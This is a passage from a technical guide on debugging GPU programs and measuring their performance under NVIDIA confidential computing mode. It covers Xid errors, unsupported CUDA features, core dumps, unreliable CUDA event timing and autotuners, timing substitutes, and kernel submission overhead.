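1. *Force synchronous launches.* With the environment variable `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, the CPU waits for each kernel to finish before it continues. The error then usually appears at the right call, although the program runs more slowly and a fault that depends on timing may disappear. The setting has two other limits. If the code does not check for errors after each launch, the message still comes from a later call, as it did in the guide's test program. And if the kernel belongs to a CUDA graph (a captured group of kernels submitted together), the message identifies only the graph. Running the model without graphs, which vLLM allows with `--enforce-eager`, gets around this.

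2. *Read the error code and the driver's log.* "Illegal address" suggests a bad pointer or index, and "not supported" suggests a call that confidential mode forbids. The driver may also have logged an Xid message, a numbered error report.

3. *Reduce the job to a minimal program.* Replace the model with the one operation that fails, then shrink its inputs until the failure disappears. A program of 30 lines with made-up numbers contains no weights or prompts, so the researcher can run it on another machine or send it to NVIDIA.

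4. *Run the same binary with confidential mode on and off.* Keep the driver, the VM image and the inputs the same. A program that fails in both modes has an ordinary bug. If it fails only in production mode, the likely causes are an unsupported feature or a fault in the driver.

Step 4 requires many runs if the fault is intermittent. If the fault occurs in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten runs in CC-Off will all succeed by luck. Thirty runs reduce that chance to about 4%.

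### Xid messages

Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* describes an Xid message as an error report that the NVIDIA driver prints to the OS kernel log. In confidential computing the driver runs inside the VM, so the message appears in the VM's log, where `dmesg` can show it, and the host operator does not normally see it. NVIDIA gives these names to the Xids that are most useful here:

| Xid | NVIDIA's name | Usual meaning |
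|---|---|---|
| 13 | GR: SW Notify Error | A kernel did something illegal, such as reading past the end of an array |
| 31 | FIFO: MMU Error | The program used an invalid memory address |
| 43 | Reset Channel Verif Error | The GPU stopped the program's work after a software fault |
| 45 | OS: Preemptive Channel Removal | The driver cleaned up after an earlier error, or after someone killed the program |
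| 79 | GPU has fallen off the bus | The driver has lost contact with the GPU |
| 119, 120 | GSP RPC Timeout / GSP Error | The GPU System Processor failed or did not answer the driver |

Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle Recoverable Xid Errors?* classifies Xid errors 31 and 43 as non-hardware faults and recommends rerunning the job before examining the code.

Several Xids often appear together, so the whole log is worth keeping, including timestamps. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* links to a spreadsheet of rules that match these combinations to recommended actions for tenants, such as `RESTART_APP`, `RESET_GPU` or `CONTACT_SUPPORT`. On a protected GPU, a researcher should save the log before a reset and will probably need the host operator's help to perform it.

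The lack of an Xid is meaningful only if the driver can log one. A good test is to run a kernel that deliberately writes outside its memory. If this produces an Xid on the machine, a failure there without one probably did not involve a GPU fault.

### Errors caused by confidential mode

Some programs fail in production mode because they use features that the mode does not support. NVIDIA lists these in the R580 release notes, along with a few failures whose error codes are misleading. Apart from `cudaHostRegister`, which the section on memory errors covers, the most relevant are:

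| What the program does | Where it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies between CPU memory and a CUDA array, for example with `cudaMemcpy2DToArray` | Production mode and Protected PCIe | Unsupported |
| Imports memory or semaphores from outside CUDA, or shares data with OpenGL or Vulkan | Production mode and Protected PCIe | Unsupported |
| Lets a network card access GPU memory directly (GPUDirect RDMA) | Production mode and Protected PCIe | Unsupported |
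| Makes a GPU queue wait for or write a value in memory from `cudaMallocHost` | Production mode and Protected PCIe | Unsupported |
| Copies between the CPU and imported memory on a GPU that the process cannot see | Protected PCIe | May end in `cudaErrorLaunchFailure` |
| Synchronizes one kernel across several GPUs with `multi_grid_group::sync` | Protected PCIe | `cudaErrorIllegalAddress` |
| Uses multicast functions such as `cuMulticastCreate` | Protected PCIe | Unsupported |

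A CUDA array is GPU memory arranged for image-like data. Copying data into one from the CPU may require rearranging it, which the secure copy cannot do. Copying the data to ordinary GPU memory first and then into the array should avoid this, because the restriction covers only copies to and from the CPU.

Failures in the wait-and-write functions are confusing because `cudaMallocHost` succeeds and the program fails only when it passes the resulting pointer to a function such as `cuStreamWaitValue32`.

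The two misleading error codes in Protected PCIe could waste even more time. A copy causes the "launch failure" error, which normally points to a kernel, and this error can also surface late. A correct program gets "illegal address" if it uses this kind of multi-GPU synchronization, although the code normally means a bad pointer. One replacement is to split the kernel in two and synchronize the GPUs from the CPU in between.

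NVIDIA also expects two of its sample programs, `simpleIPC` and `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest`, to fail in Protected PCIe mode. Administrators often use `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest` to check the links between GPUs, but its failure in this mode does not mean that a link is broken.

#### Exhausted encryption counters

A long job in Protected PCIe can also crash because it runs out of initialization vectors (IVs). The driver and the GPU encrypt each transfer with a key and an IV, a number that must never repeat under the same key. Reusing an IV could reveal information about both messages and help an attacker forge new ones. When the IVs run out, transfers stop completing and the application crashes.

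Each IV on the H100 has 96 bits. If all 96 formed one counter that rose by one per transfer, a job making 100,000 transfers a second could run for far longer than the age of the universe before exhausting it. The warning therefore suggests that the usable counter is much smaller. A 32-bit counter, for example, would run out after about 12 hours at the same rate. NVIDIA does not give the actual size in the notes.

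In February 2024, NVIDIA listed this crash for single H100s as well, because the driver could not yet change keys. The R580 driver notes list it only for Protected PCIe, where the driver still could not change keys. That driver could not change keys on single Blackwell GPUs either, so they might have the same problem, although NVIDIA does not list it.

The likely sign is a job that always fails after roughly the same number of transfers, regardless of what it computes. Restarting only the program may not help. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the VM, which creates new keys. Because this interrupts the job, long jobs should save their progress regularly.

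### A failure in cuFFT

A user's April 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cuFFT (libcufft) crashes on H100 in Confidential Computing (CC) mode*, shows how far a researcher can get without a debugger. cuFFT is NVIDIA's library for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. A program first creates a "plan" for a transform of a given size and type. The library works out the internal steps from this plan, according to NVIDIA's *cuFFT API Reference*.

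The machine was a confidential VM with an H100 and driver 590.48.01. The simplest failing call, `cufftEstimate1d`, estimates the workspace needed for a transform of 512 numbers, which the user describes as a CPU calculation that doesn't use the GPU. The call succeeded with confidential mode off, but with the mode on, both it and the functions that create a plan returned `CUFFT_INTERNAL_ERROR`.

That code alone does not implicate confidential mode, because another user got it on an ordinary Windows machine in the thread *Cufft JIT LTO Store callback reporting internal driver error*. The evidence comes from the user's checks:

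| Check | Result | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Same binary on an H100 with the mode off, and on an A100 | Works | A mistake in the program or a damaged library |
| Sizes 256, 512, 1,024 and 4,096 | All fail | A problem with one size |
| cuFFT from CUDA 12.8 and from CUDA 13.0 | Both fail | A bug new to one release |
| Calls from C, Python and PyTorch | All fail | A bug in PyTorch |
| Free GPU memory | 78 GB | A lack of memory |
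| Memory allocation, copies and a cuBLAS matrix multiplication | Work | A GPU that is not ready, or a broken CUDA installation |
| Compiling a trivial kernel while the program runs | Works | A broken run-time compiler |
| CUDA's last error, and the OS kernel log | No error, no Xid | A crashed kernel |
| Loading all GPU code at start-up | Still fails | A problem with delayed loading |

Turning on cuFFT's own logging produced no output. Creating an empty plan also worked, so the failure occurs when cuFFT fills in the details.

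The comparison with the mode off may not isolate the mode's effect. The user writes that it used the same H100 and driver, but also describes the working H100 as part of a separate computing environment, so the VM, the CPU's memory protection and the GPU's mode may all have changed. Testing an ordinary VM with the same driver and a GPU in CC-Off would separate them. The user also confirmed the mode with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f`, which may not distinguish production mode from developer-tools mode.

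The user suspects that confidential mode prevents cuFFT from reading GPU properties such as shared-memory size. The only reply states this as fact but reports no test, so the explanation is unconfirmed. There is some reason to doubt it, because the failed call still returned a workspace size of 2,048 bytes, exactly enough for 512 four-byte numbers. cuFFT may therefore have finished estimating the workspace size before something else failed.

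A short program could test the explanation by printing the GPU's properties in both modes. If the values matched, the simplest version of the explanation would be wrong. The next test would be to trace the estimate's system calls in each mode and look for the first one whose result differs. System-call tracing works in production mode, so this test needs no GPU tool.

Parts of the driver in the VM may also have come from different releases. The user's driver reported CUDA version 13.0, but NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* pairs the R590 driver series with CUDA 13.1.

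No solution has appeared in the thread, and NVIDIA's forum index still showed a single reply in August 2026. CUDA 13.4 Update 1 includes a newer cuFFT (12.4.0.43), so rerunning the minimal program with that release and its matching driver is a sensible test.

Meanwhile, a program can avoid cuFFT by running the transform on the CPU inside the VM or, since cuBLAS works, by writing it as a matrix multiplication. A transform of 512 real numbers has 257 complex results, each with two parts, so it is equivalent to multiplying by a fixed 512 × 514 matrix. That takes 263,168 multiplications, which is many more than a fast Fourier transform needs but very little work for an H100.

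#### A similar report without the comparison

In another report, on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user could not encode video with the NVENC encoder on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in confidential computing mode. The encoder reported that it was out of memory, although the 96 GB card was mostly idle and this was its first encoding session. Two independent programs failed at the same call, while decoding worked. Nobody ran the job with the mode off, so it is unclear whether the mode caused the failure.

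These checks make a bug in either program unlikely, and a real memory shortage seems implausible. The checks do not show whether confidential mode is responsible. The user asked NVIDIA whether the encoder should work with the mode off but did not report trying it, and NVIDIA has not answered in the thread.

### GPU core dumps

A core dump identifies the kernel that failed even when the error message comes from a later call. When a GPU thread crashes, the hardware raises an exception and passes it to the driver. Normally the driver just marks the context as unusable. With core dumps turned on, it first writes the state of the GPU to a file. Kaichao You recommends setting four environment variables:

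| Variable | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=1` | Turns core dumps on |
| `CUDA_COREDUMP_SHOW_PROGRESS=1` | Prints the exception, the kernel's name and the file's location |
| `CUDA_COREDUMP_FILE` | Sets where the file goes, so that it can outlive a container |
| `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS` | Leaves out chosen parts, for example with `skip_global_memory` |

The last setting matters for large models because a full dump includes the contents of GPU memory, which include the weights and can total hundreds of gigabytes. A dump without the memory contents is much smaller and still shows which kernel failed and where.

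To read the file, the researcher starts cuda-gdb and enters `target cudacore` followed by the path. In one of the guide's examples, a PyTorch program crashed inside a CUDA graph, and synchronous launches could only show that something in the graph had failed. The dump identified a kernel that fills memory with a constant and showed that the program had launched it with 40,960 blocks of 128 threads, far too many for such a small network. That led to the line that had made an array about a million times too long. Compiling with `-lineinfo` lets the dump show the source line as well.

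Many failures do not produce a dump. The cuFFT error would not, because no GPU thread crashed, and neither would a failed memory request or a hardware fault on a link between GPUs. A dump may also record a harmless error. For example, if several GPUs share memory and one process exits first, the others may report illegal accesses during an otherwise normal shutdown.

By default the program also aborts, and Linux may then write a separate dump of its CPU memory, which could contain prompts. Running `ulimit -c 0` beforehand normally prevents this dump. The `skip_abort` flag, which keeps the program running, is riskier because a real job could continue with corrupted data. In *Cuda core dump with skip_abort will ignore an illegal memory access error*, a user with H100s found that a test program finished as if nothing had gone wrong after an illegal memory access.

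NVIDIA removed the environment variable for "lightweight" core dumps in CUDA 13.0, so older instructions may no longer work. Programs can also configure dumps through NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, which is useful if a platform's policy fixes the environment variables.

#### Support in each mode

Core dumps work in CC-Off mode. They probably also work in developer-tools mode, because NVIDIA supports live debugging there and a debugger needs access to the same registers and memory as a core dump.

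It is unclear whether dumps work in production mode or Protected PCIe mode, because NVIDIA's notes are ambiguous and no published test shows a dump from a GPU in production mode.

To check whether dumps work on a new machine, the researcher can run the faulty test kernel from the first checks with the four variables set and GPU memory left out of the dump. Dumps work if the driver prints the kernel's name and writes a file that cuda-gdb can open. If the driver prints only the name, that may still be enough to find the fault. If the program returns only the usual error, running the same test in CC-Off will show whether the settings are correct.

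A related variable, `CUDA_DEVICE_WAITS_ON_EXCEPTION=1`, pauses the GPU after a crash until someone attaches a debugger. This could be useful in developer-tools mode, but in production mode it could leave the job waiting for a debugger that cannot attach, so it should not stay in a script that runs in both modes.

### Assertions, printed messages and Compute Sanitizer

An assertion is a check inside a kernel, such as whether an index is smaller than the array's length. If it fails, the kernel stops and CUDA prints the file, line and thread. PyTorch uses assertions to catch bad indices. Researchers can also add them to their own kernels. This is often better than relying on illegal access errors, because an index that is slightly too large may read other valid data without causing an error.

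CUDA may not write a core dump file when device assertions fail. *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens* describes a PyTorch program with bad indices that triggered the dump process, but the file sometimes did not appear.

A kernel can also print values with `printf`. The messages go into a fixed-size buffer in GPU memory, and the program collects them later, for example when it synchronizes with the GPU. If too many threads print, new messages overwrite old ones. The kernel in the core-dump example had more than five million threads, so only one thread, or those with suspicious values, should print. A crash can also destroy uncollected messages.

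NVIDIA does not list assertions or `printf` among the features that confidential mode disables. Both add code to the program rather than relying on performance counters, so they should work in production mode. The first checks on a new machine could include a failing assertion and a `printf` call.

Compute Sanitizer finds errors that do not crash the program. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* recommends its `memcheck` tool, along with cuda-gdb, for suspected programming errors. Its support under confidential computing depends on the tool:

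| Tool | What it finds | Under confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| `memcheck` | Accesses outside allocated memory | Not excluded, so it probably works |
| `initcheck` | Reads of memory that nothing has written | Not excluded, so it probably works |
| `synccheck` | Incorrect synchronization between threads | Not excluded, so it probably works |
| `racecheck` | Threads that access the same shared memory in an unsafe order | Unsupported |
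| Leak checking in `memcheck` | Memory that the program never frees | Disabled in version 2026.1.1; unclear in 2026.3 |

NVIDIA lists the restriction on `racecheck` in the notes for version 2026.3. The notes for 2026.1.1 also list leak checking as disabled. Neither set of notes distinguishes between production and developer-tools modes. The newer notes omit the leak-checking restriction, perhaps because NVIDIA fixed the problem, but they list no fix.

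The sanitizer makes programs much slower, so it is best run on the minimal program. It also turns off ordinary core dumps, but its `--generate-coredump` option can produce a replacement.

The sanitizer can report false errors in AI programs. NVIDIA warns that versions up to CUDA 13.4 may flag harmless memory reads inside cuBLAS as invalid. The GPU fills in zeros at the end of certain short copies, and the sanitizer reports this as an out-of-bounds read.

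cuBLAS has also had real errors of this kind. In the CUDA 13.3 Update 1 notes, NVIDIA lists a bug that makes some batched multiplications read outside their memory on GPUs with compute capability 12.0 or 12.1, a group that includes the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. In rare cases the result is an illegal access. A researcher who sees one in a cuBLAS kernel should therefore check the release notes for that version before rewriting any code.

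### No GPU checkpoints

A checkpoint of the whole GPU program would help with faults that take hours to appear, because the researcher could save the program's state shortly before the crash and restart from there repeatedly. NVIDIA's `cuda-checkpoint` tool can do this on ordinary GPUs. In the forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user who tried it in confidential mode got the error "operation not supported". The reply treated the question as a feature request.

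According to the same thread, live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, is also unsupported because a malicious operator could move the data to their own machine. However, Google Cloud has offered live migration since February 2024 for some confidential VMs that use AMD's older SEV technology and have no GPU.

Programs can still save their own progress, because this requires only ordinary copies from the GPU. A training program can write its weights, optimizer state, step number and random seeds to the VM's encrypted disk. For an inference server, saving the recent requests in order, with their seeds and settings, may be enough. Replaying them will usually reproduce a fault that depends on the inputs, but may not reproduce one that depends on timing or on where data sat in GPU memory.

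## Measuring time without CUDA events or kernel profilers

In production mode, a researcher can time GPU work with the GPU's `%globaltimer` clock or with a CPU clock. CUDA events, the usual method, give unreliable durations in this mode.

### How CUDA events go wrong

A CUDA event is a marker that a program places in a stream, which is a queue of work for the GPU. To time a kernel, the program places one event before it and one after it, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. The program waits for the second event and then calls `cudaEventElapsedTime` to get the difference. According to NVIDIA's *Event Management*, this result has a resolution of about 0.5 microseconds.

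Event times can be wrong even in CC-Off mode, because work from other streams may run between the two markers. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Concurrent kernel timing with cudaEvents* found that this could make the estimate useless.

In production mode, the duration can be negative. Asad and Grunseid saw this on transfers through the bounce buffers and describe it as a deliberate defence against timing side channels, but NVIDIA does not give that reason. In the R580 notes of August 2025, NVIDIA lists the function as unsupported but says a future release might enable it. It lists functions that are "incompatible" with confidential computing, such as `cudaHostRegister`, separately. In the operations guide published later that year, NVIDIA calls the function "Inaccurate. Not recommended" in both the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe. Because NVIDIA might support it later, the function seems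 more likely to be unfinished than permanently restricted for security.

The problem persisted after R580, since Asad and Grunseid encountered it on a driver that NVIDIA released eight months later. To check a newer driver, a researcher can write a kernel that loops until `%globaltimer` has advanced by 10 milliseconds, and time it with CUDA events. The test should run several hundred times, with copies between the CPU and GPU after each run. Every result should be slightly above 10 milliseconds. A few plausible results are not enough, because a wrong duration can also be positive.

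NVIDIA's warnings cover only elapsed time, so programs can still use events to make one piece of work wait for another. Creating these events with timing disabled is a useful precaution, because any code that tries to read a duration from them gets an error instead of a wrong number.

### Autotuners that choose the wrong kernel

Bad event times can also slow down a program whose user never measures anything. Many AI libraries contain an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel, such as versions that divide a matrix into tiles of different sizes, and keeps the fastest. *Autotuning* describes the autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models. For each new input shape, the autotuner runs each candidate ten times by default and reuses the fastest whenever that shape appears again.

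Suppose an autotuner is choosing between candidate A, which takes 1.2 milliseconds, and candidate B, which takes 2.0, but CUDA events time B at −0.3 milliseconds. The autotuner picks B, and every later call takes 67% longer than it should. The answers are still correct and no error appears, so the researcher might blame the slowdown on encryption.

More candidates make this more likely. One example in FlashInfer's documentation has 352. If each had just a 1% chance of a negative time, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did, and a candidate with a negative time would win.

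The fix is to time the candidates with `%globaltimer`. How far this has spread depends on the library:

- **FlashInfer** has the fix. According to Smithery's *Guide for benchmarking FlashInfer kernels with CUPTI timing*, a repost of FlashInfer's own instructions, the autotuner switches to `%globaltimer` when it detects confidential computing. Setting `FLASHINFER_AUTOTUNE_TIMER=globaltimer` forces the switch if detection fails.
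- **SGLang**, a program for serving language models, has a development branch called `cc-fixes` with a `%globaltimer` autotuner, which Asad and Grunseid used. SGLang can also use FlashInfer's autotuner, so a recent version of FlashInfer should fix that part without the branch.
- **Triton**, a language for writing GPU kernels, has its own autotuner, which normally uses CUDA events. Searching the installed version for `elapsed_time` or `enable_timing` is a quick way to check.
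- **vLLM** uses kernels from several libraries, including FlashInfer and Triton, so each library's timer needs checking.

Asad and Grunseid made this change along with two others and did not report its effect separately, so it is unclear how much a bad autotuner reduces speed in practice.

FlashInfer's fix does not cover its benchmarking function, `bench_gpu_time`. The function's documented default is CUDA events, with CUPTI as an option, and neither is dependable in production mode.

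#### Saved tuning results

FlashInfer can save its choices to a file and load them later without timing anything. When it loads the file, it checks that the GPU model and library versions match, but the documented checks do not include confidential computing mode.

A researcher can therefore tune on a matching GPU in CC-Off mode and load the file in production. The fastest kernel should usually be the same in both modes, since confidential mode hardly slows computation on the GPU. One exception is code that uses Programmatic Dependent Launch, which lets a kernel start before the previous one has finished. NVIDIA warns that these kernels don't overlap as expected in confidential mode, except within CUDA graphs. Tuning also exposes the model's layer shapes to the operator of the CC-Off machine, so the model owner may need to provide that machine.

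The missing check also lets bad tuning choices remain in a saved file after someone corrects the timer. According to SGLang's *Environment Variables*, SGLang reuses saved FlashInfer results by default, and setting `SGLANG_FLASHINFER_AUTOTUNE_CACHE=0` turns this off. It is safest to delete old tuning files after changing the timer.

Recent FlashInfer files record the winner's time as `time_ms`, and a negative or impossibly short value means the tuning was bad. A different winner in each mode is weaker evidence of bad tuning. In FlashInfer's example with 352 candidates, the best two differed by only 0.08%, so a second run could easily choose the other even with a perfect clock.

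### Substitutes for event timing

| Method | Best use | Resolution | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `%globaltimer` | One kernel, or part of one | Nominally 1 nanosecond, but often coarser | Includes gaps while the GPU waits for the CPU |
| Wall-clock time around a synchronization | An operation repeated many times | A few microseconds for the whole measurement | Includes CPU work and submission |
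| End-to-end throughput | Comparing two configurations | A few percent for a single run | Does not locate the cause |
| NVTX ranges | Stages of the CPU program | About a microsecond | May cover only the submission of GPU work |
| CPU sampling with `perf` | CPU functions that use the most time | About 10 milliseconds at 99 samples a second | Can confuse waiting with work |
| System-call tracing | Requests to the driver | About a microsecond | Slows the program it traces |

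These methods measure different things, so a comparison between production and CC-Off should use the same one in both.

#### `%globaltimer` inside a kernel

Modular's *global_perf_counter_ns* describes `%globaltimer` as a nanosecond timer shared by all of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that run kernels, so a program can compare times from different parts of the chip. The value may not change every nanosecond, and on some GPUs it has changed only about once a microsecond. A program can find the timer's actual resolution by reading it repeatedly and noting the smallest increase. This check is worth repeating on new hardware because NVIDIA intends the register for its own tools and may change it on future GPUs.

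The simplest approach is to run a tiny kernel before and after the one being timed. This also works for library kernels that the researcher cannot edit.

```cuda
__global__ void stamp(unsigned long long *out) {
    unsigned long long t;
    asm volatile("mov.u64 %0, %%globaltimer;" : "=l"(t));
    *out = t;
}

// "times" points to GPU memory with room for two values
stamp<<<1, 1, 0, stream>>>(times);
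my_kernel<<<blocks, threads, 0, stream>>>(data);
stamp<<<1, 1, 0, stream>>>(times + 1);
cudaStreamSynchronize(stream);
// copy both values to the CPU and subtract the first from the second
```

Timing a short kernel with a stamp before and after it can badly overstate its run time. Asad and Grunseid found that each submission took about 16 microseconds in production mode. If `my_kernel` runs for only 5 microseconds, the GPU finishes it and then waits for the second stamp to arrive. The stamps are about 32 microseconds apart because two submissions separate them, one for the kernel and one for the second stamp.

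Putting the stamps and many repetitions of the kernel into one CUDA graph avoids the problem, since the CPU then makes a single submission. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a test with 96,000 matrix multiplications in one graph. The run lasted about seven seconds, so the launch time was negligible.

If the researcher can edit the kernel, each block of threads can record its start and end times. The kernel's duration is the latest end minus the earliest start. Apache TVM's *In-kernel profiling with CudaProfiler* describes a tool that does this for separate regions of a kernel and turns the results into a timeline. The tool should work in production mode because it needs only `%globaltimer` and ordinary GPU memory. It can show which part of a kernel is slow, but not why. Recording each event requires a timer read and a write to GPU memory, and every thread in the region must also execute a fence,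 an instruction that keeps its memory accesses in order. This overhead will make very short regions look longer than they are.

#### Wall-clock time

A CPU clock works in every mode if the program waits for the GPU before starting and before stopping it:

```python
import time, torch

for _ in range(10):            # warm up
    run()
torch.cuda.synchronize()       # finish earlier work
start = time.perf_counter()
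for _ in range(1000):
    run()
torch.cuda.synchronize()       # wait for the GPU
print((time.perf_counter() - start) / 1000)
```

The measured time includes the CPU's work. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, a submission takes about 3.5 microseconds with confidential computing off. The CPU can therefore keep the GPU supplied with 5-microsecond kernels, and the loop gives roughly 5 microseconds per run. In production the same loop gives about 16 microseconds, so the kernel would appear to run three times slower even though its execution time on the GPU hasn't changed. The effect is small for long kernels.

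Leaving out the second synchronization especially distorts comparisons of data transfers. In PyTorch, a copy from pinned memory with `non_blocking=True` normally returns before the transfer finishes. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that in confidential mode the call blocks the CPU thread for the whole transfer. Without the synchronization, the researcher would be comparing the time to request a copy in normal mode with the time to finish one in confidential mode.

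The clock also keeps running if the host pauses the VM, so it is better to repeat the whole measurement several times and take the median.

#### End-to-end throughput

Throughput, such as tokens generated per second, matters most to a user and can be measured without special access to the GPU. Measuring small differences requires repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs varied by about 2 percentage points, and one of their single-run comparisons made confidential mode look 2.4% faster. For their main comparison, they used the median of five runs in each mode.

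For non-streaming requests, SGLang by default passes on intermediate output only every 50 tokens, which can make the first token seem late. Its documentation recommends setting `SGLANG_FORCE_STREAM_INTERVAL=1` to measure time to first token accurately.

#### Tools on the CPU side

NVTX is NVIDIA's library for labelling stretches of CPU code, which Nsight Systems displays as named ranges on its timeline. In SGLang, `SGLANG_ENABLE_NVTX_SCHEDULER=1` turns on built-in labels for stages such as receiving requests, and `SGLANG_ENABLE_NVTX_FORWARD=1` labels each step with its type and batch size. Outside confidential mode, Nsight Systems can match a range to the GPU work it started. Without GPU tracing, a range around a kernel launch shows only how long the launch took on the CPU. Adding a synchronization inside the range includes the GPU's time, but slows the program because the CPU and GPU can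 no longer work at the same time.

The Linux tool `perf` interrupts a program at intervals and notes which function is running. Asad and Grunseid recommend sampling by the CPU clock, which avoids the hardware counters that a confidential VM may lack:

`perf record -e cpu-clock -F 99 -g -p PID -- sleep 30`

This takes about 2,970 samples from one busy thread. A function that uses 10% of the thread's time should appear in about 297 of them, with a typical random error of 16 samples, or about half a percentage point. The bigger risk is misreading a thread that is waiting for the GPU. According to NVIDIA, a thread that waits for an event normally checks it in a continuous loop, so `perf` counts the wait as CPU work. If the program uses a blocking wait, the thread sleeps and this kind of sampling misses the wait.

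System-call tracing shows when the program sends a request to the driver and how long the CPU spends on it. `strace -c` counts the calls, and `strace -T` gives the duration of each. The number of `ioctl` calls may differ from the number of kernels, because the driver can also submit work by writing to memory it shares with the GPU. `strace` stops the program at every traced call, so it is better for finding an unusual call than for measuring speed.

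### Why traced runs cannot supply throughput figures

Tracing adds time to each event it records, so it slows some programs much more than others. If a tracer adds 2 microseconds to each kernel submission, a step with 181 separate submissions becomes 362 microseconds slower, while the same step submitted as one CUDA graph becomes only 2 microseconds slower. Comparing the two traced runs would exaggerate the benefit of the graph, and subtracting a fixed percentage from both would not correct this.

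GPU tracing also requires developer-tools mode, so its timings do not come from production mode. A sensible order is to measure throughput in production mode with every tool off, trace a separate run to find a likely cause, and repeat the throughput measurement after making a change.

### Pauses from encryption-key changes

A job that normally runs at a steady speed may occasionally pause while the driver replaces its encryption keys. In its 2024 notes, NVIDIA promises confidentiality only up to the limits of the AES-GCM standard. Someone who controls the host can record the encrypted traffic, and the more data a single key protects, the more material they have for attacking it. Changing the key limits this risk, but programs can't submit kernels or copy data until the change is complete.

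NVIDIA's R580 notes do not give the length of the pause, but even a short one can distort a brief benchmark. For example, fifty steps of 20 milliseconds take one second, and a half-second pause during one step would raise the average to 30 milliseconds while leaving the median at 20. Recording the time of every step makes the pause visible, and setting `SGLANG_LOG_MS=1` does this in SGLang.

Production mode has no supported way to confirm that a key change caused a pause, because the CUPTI record of key changes is unavailable there. Other events can cause similar pauses, such as Python's garbage collection, which `SGLANG_LOG_GC=1` logs. If the driver changes keys after a certain amount of traffic, doubling the data copied in each step should roughly halve the number of steps between pauses. A pause that comes every ten minutes regardless of traffic probably has another cause.

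With driver R580, neither Blackwell nor Protected PCIe supports key changes, so a key change can't explain a pause in either case. Users of newer drivers can check the release notes to see whether this has changed.

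## Finding the cause of a slow job

In production mode, a slow job usually loses time waiting for the CPU or for other GPUs, while the GPU's own computing hardly slows down. A researcher can find the cause without performance counters by recording the GPU's utilization and power, then changing one setting at a time.

### Where the time goes

Yang, Sonji and Jog divide a GPU program's running time into four parts:

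total = (1 − α) × copying + launching + (1 − β) × executing + other

Launching includes any wait between one kernel submission and the next. Executing includes the time a kernel queues on the GPU before it starts. "Other" is mostly allocating and freeing memory. The symbol α is the share of copying time that overlaps with other work, and β is the share of a kernel's time that passes while the CPU is still launching work. If a job copies data for 10 milliseconds and α is 0.8, copying adds only 2 milliseconds to the total.

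They ran a set of standard benchmark programs on an H100, with these average results:

| Part | Time with confidential computing on |
|---|---|
| Copying data | 5.80 times as long |
| Launching a kernel | 1.42 times as long |
| Waiting between launches | 1.43 times as long |
| Queuing on the GPU | 2.32 times as long |
| Executing an ordinary kernel | 0.48% longer |
| Executing a kernel that uses managed memory | 188.87 times as long as an ordinary kernel with confidential computing off |

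These figures come from developer-tools mode and a 2024 driver, so the exact ratios may not hold in production mode today. The contrast between ordinary kernels and everything else is more reliable, because later studies on other GPUs found it too.

Managed memory made kernels 5.29 times slower even with confidential computing off, so confidential computing accounts for a further factor of about 36 in the managed-memory figure. That figure is an average of slowdowns ranging from 1.08 times to more than 164,000 times, depending on how often a kernel needs data that is not yet on the GPU. If the kernels themselves have become drastically slower, managed memory is the first thing to suspect.

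A large increase in launch time may not slow a job at all if its kernels run long enough for the CPU to keep up. In the H100 tests, a clustering program that made 1,611 launches of short kernels slowed down as its launches took longer, while programs with long kernels hid most of the extra launch time.

### What each kernel submission costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of a submission on B200s. They compared pairs of runs on one machine with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential computing setting and whether the VM was confidential. Because they changed both together, the results can't separate the CPU's share of the overhead from the GPU's. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential AI company, which gives them a reason to prefer low figures, although they also published some very high ones.

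One kernel submission took 3.45 microseconds with confidential computing off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes. This suggests a simple rule:

extra time per step = submissions per step × 12.25 microseconds

Asad and Grunseid applied the rule to vLLM running a model with 9 billion parameters on one B200, with eight requests at a time. Speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Under the rule, the extra 2.28 milliseconds equals about 186 submissions. They say this matches the way vLLM splits its CUDA graphs, but the match is weak evidence for the rule because they worked backward from the slowdown and report no separate count of submissions.

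Their synthetic test program is a better check, because its number of launches is known. It imitates one step of a language model with about 181 launches:

| How the program submits work | Off (µs per step) | On (µs per step) | Extra (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately ("eager" mode) | 2,644 | 6,358 | 3,714 |
| Everything in one CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 89 |

Dividing 3,714 by 181 gives 20.5 microseconds per launch, two-thirds more than the rule predicts. Copying the result back to the CPU can't explain the difference, because the version with one graph does that too and loses only 89 microseconds. Perhaps launching a matrix multiplication loses more time than launching the simplest kernel, or the library submits more than one kernel for some multiplications.

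The rule can also overestimate the added time. *The Serialized Bridge* describes a 27-billion-parameter model serving 128 requests at once on a B300. With vLLM's scheduler running synchronously in both modes, confidential computing added only 0.36 milliseconds per step. Under the rule, that corresponds to 29 submissions, far fewer than the 186 inferred for a smaller model. Each step took about 27 milliseconds, which probably gave the CPU enough time to submit most kernels before the GPU needed them. The rule therefore works best for small models and small batches, and even then it gives only a rough estimate.

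The time per submission also depends on the machine. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds when eight B200s formed one confidential group. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on B300s, and about twice as much overhead in multi-GPU mode as on a single GPU. They work for Tinfoil, which also sells confidential hosting. To measure this on a new machine, a researcher can launch an empty kernel 10,000 times, synchronize once at the end and divide the elapsed CPU time by 10,000.

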